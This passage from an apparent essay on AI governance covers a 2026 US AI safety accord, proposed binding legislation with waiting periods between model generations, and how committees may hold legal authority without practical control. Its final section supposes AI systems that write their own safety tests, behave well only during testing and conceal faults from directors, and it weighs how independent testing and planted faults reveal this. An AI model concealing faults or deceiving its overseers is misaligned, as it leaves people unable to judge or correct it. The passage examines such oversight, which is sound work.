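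Governments were less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". But the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September it released a safety accord. Six AI companies signed it, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

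The US AI accord sets out four layers of control. Engineers monitor the models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still claim to comply.

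On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would be binding. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and NTV describe them:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
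- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a powerful model before using it to make later models more capable.
- Authorities could stop a company from training or using more capable models until it met safety standards.

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to keep people involved in self-improvement. It would make each round take longer, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei instead compares it to a control rod, which weakens the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

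Suppose AI systems could train a successor in 30 days, and each successor doubled the laboratory's research output. The table shows the effects of different waiting periods.

| Wait after training | Complete rounds in a year | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 14 days | 8 | 256-fold |
| 60 days | 4 | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 3 | 8-fold |

Ord's result on generation time implies that a minimum wait would also prevent growth from diverging. But the rule would have to define "new model" carefully. Chan and colleagues note that developers can improve the same model repeatedly through further training. If each improvement didn't start a new waiting period, the loop could continue at nearly full speed.

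Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. The wait would lengthen a six-month round of development by only about 8%, so for now the trial mainly tests whether such a rule is practical. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei says that no security breach prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if the work isn't finished. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

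Critics doubt that this is enough. thezvi supports risk reports and audits but thinks a company could satisfy the wording of the rules while hiding what matters. He adds that companies, wanting to protect their trade secrets, haven't given evaluators the full access they promised. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, which supports his complaint. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

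Existing rules cover little of what happens inside laboratories. Chan and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting schemes either don't adequately cover AI used for internal research or don't specify what companies must measure, citing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is a serious gap, because companies use their best models internally first. At the start of December 2026, Amodei's principles were still proposals. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress could improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it.

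### Legal authority and practical control

A law could require people to approve every important decision and still leave AI systems in practical control. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems have built a new model, and a committee of five directors must decide whether to release it and can legally refuse. The AI systems wrote and ran the safety tests, then condensed 40,000 pages of results into a ten-page report. In it, they recommend release and estimate that the chance of serious harm is 0.1% and that each month of delay would cost $2 billion.

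One director asks whether the new model might behave well only during tests. An AI system gives her a convincing explanation of why this is unlikely. She asks the company's safety staff, who consult the same AI system and agree. The directors vote unanimously for release.

Directors who follow the AI systems' report have exercised their authority properly, but they would have voted the same way if the report had been wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 models have a serious fault and the AI systems report 4 of the 5. Directors who follow every recommendation release one faulty model for every 100 reviewed, the same number as if there were no committee. Suppose an outside team also tests the models independently and finds half of the faults that the AI systems miss. If the directors act on its findings, they release one faulty model for every 200 reviewed. The outside team matters even more if the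 AI systems conceal faults. If the systems reported none of the five, the directors alone would release all five faulty models, while the team's tests would catch two or three.

The directors must also be able to reject a new model without seriously disrupting the laboratory. By the time they vote, the laboratory may already depend on the model for its research and security, and the staff who could run the old model may have left. The directors would have more control if the laboratory needed their approval before using a model internally, rather than before releasing it to the public.

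Legal authority is worth having even without practical control. It establishes who must answer for any harm, and Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have complied with AI legislation. It also lets people stop the process later if the harm becomes obvious, but this power is little use to people who can't tell when to use it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he expects the company to find out if it was.

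A company could test how much control its directors have by planting known faults in some of the evidence behind the reports they receive. Approving every recommendation wouldn't prove they had lost control, because the recommendations might all have been good. If they approved 18 out of 20 reports with serious planted faults, they would have very little ability to recognise a dangerous model, even though they had the authority to stop it.
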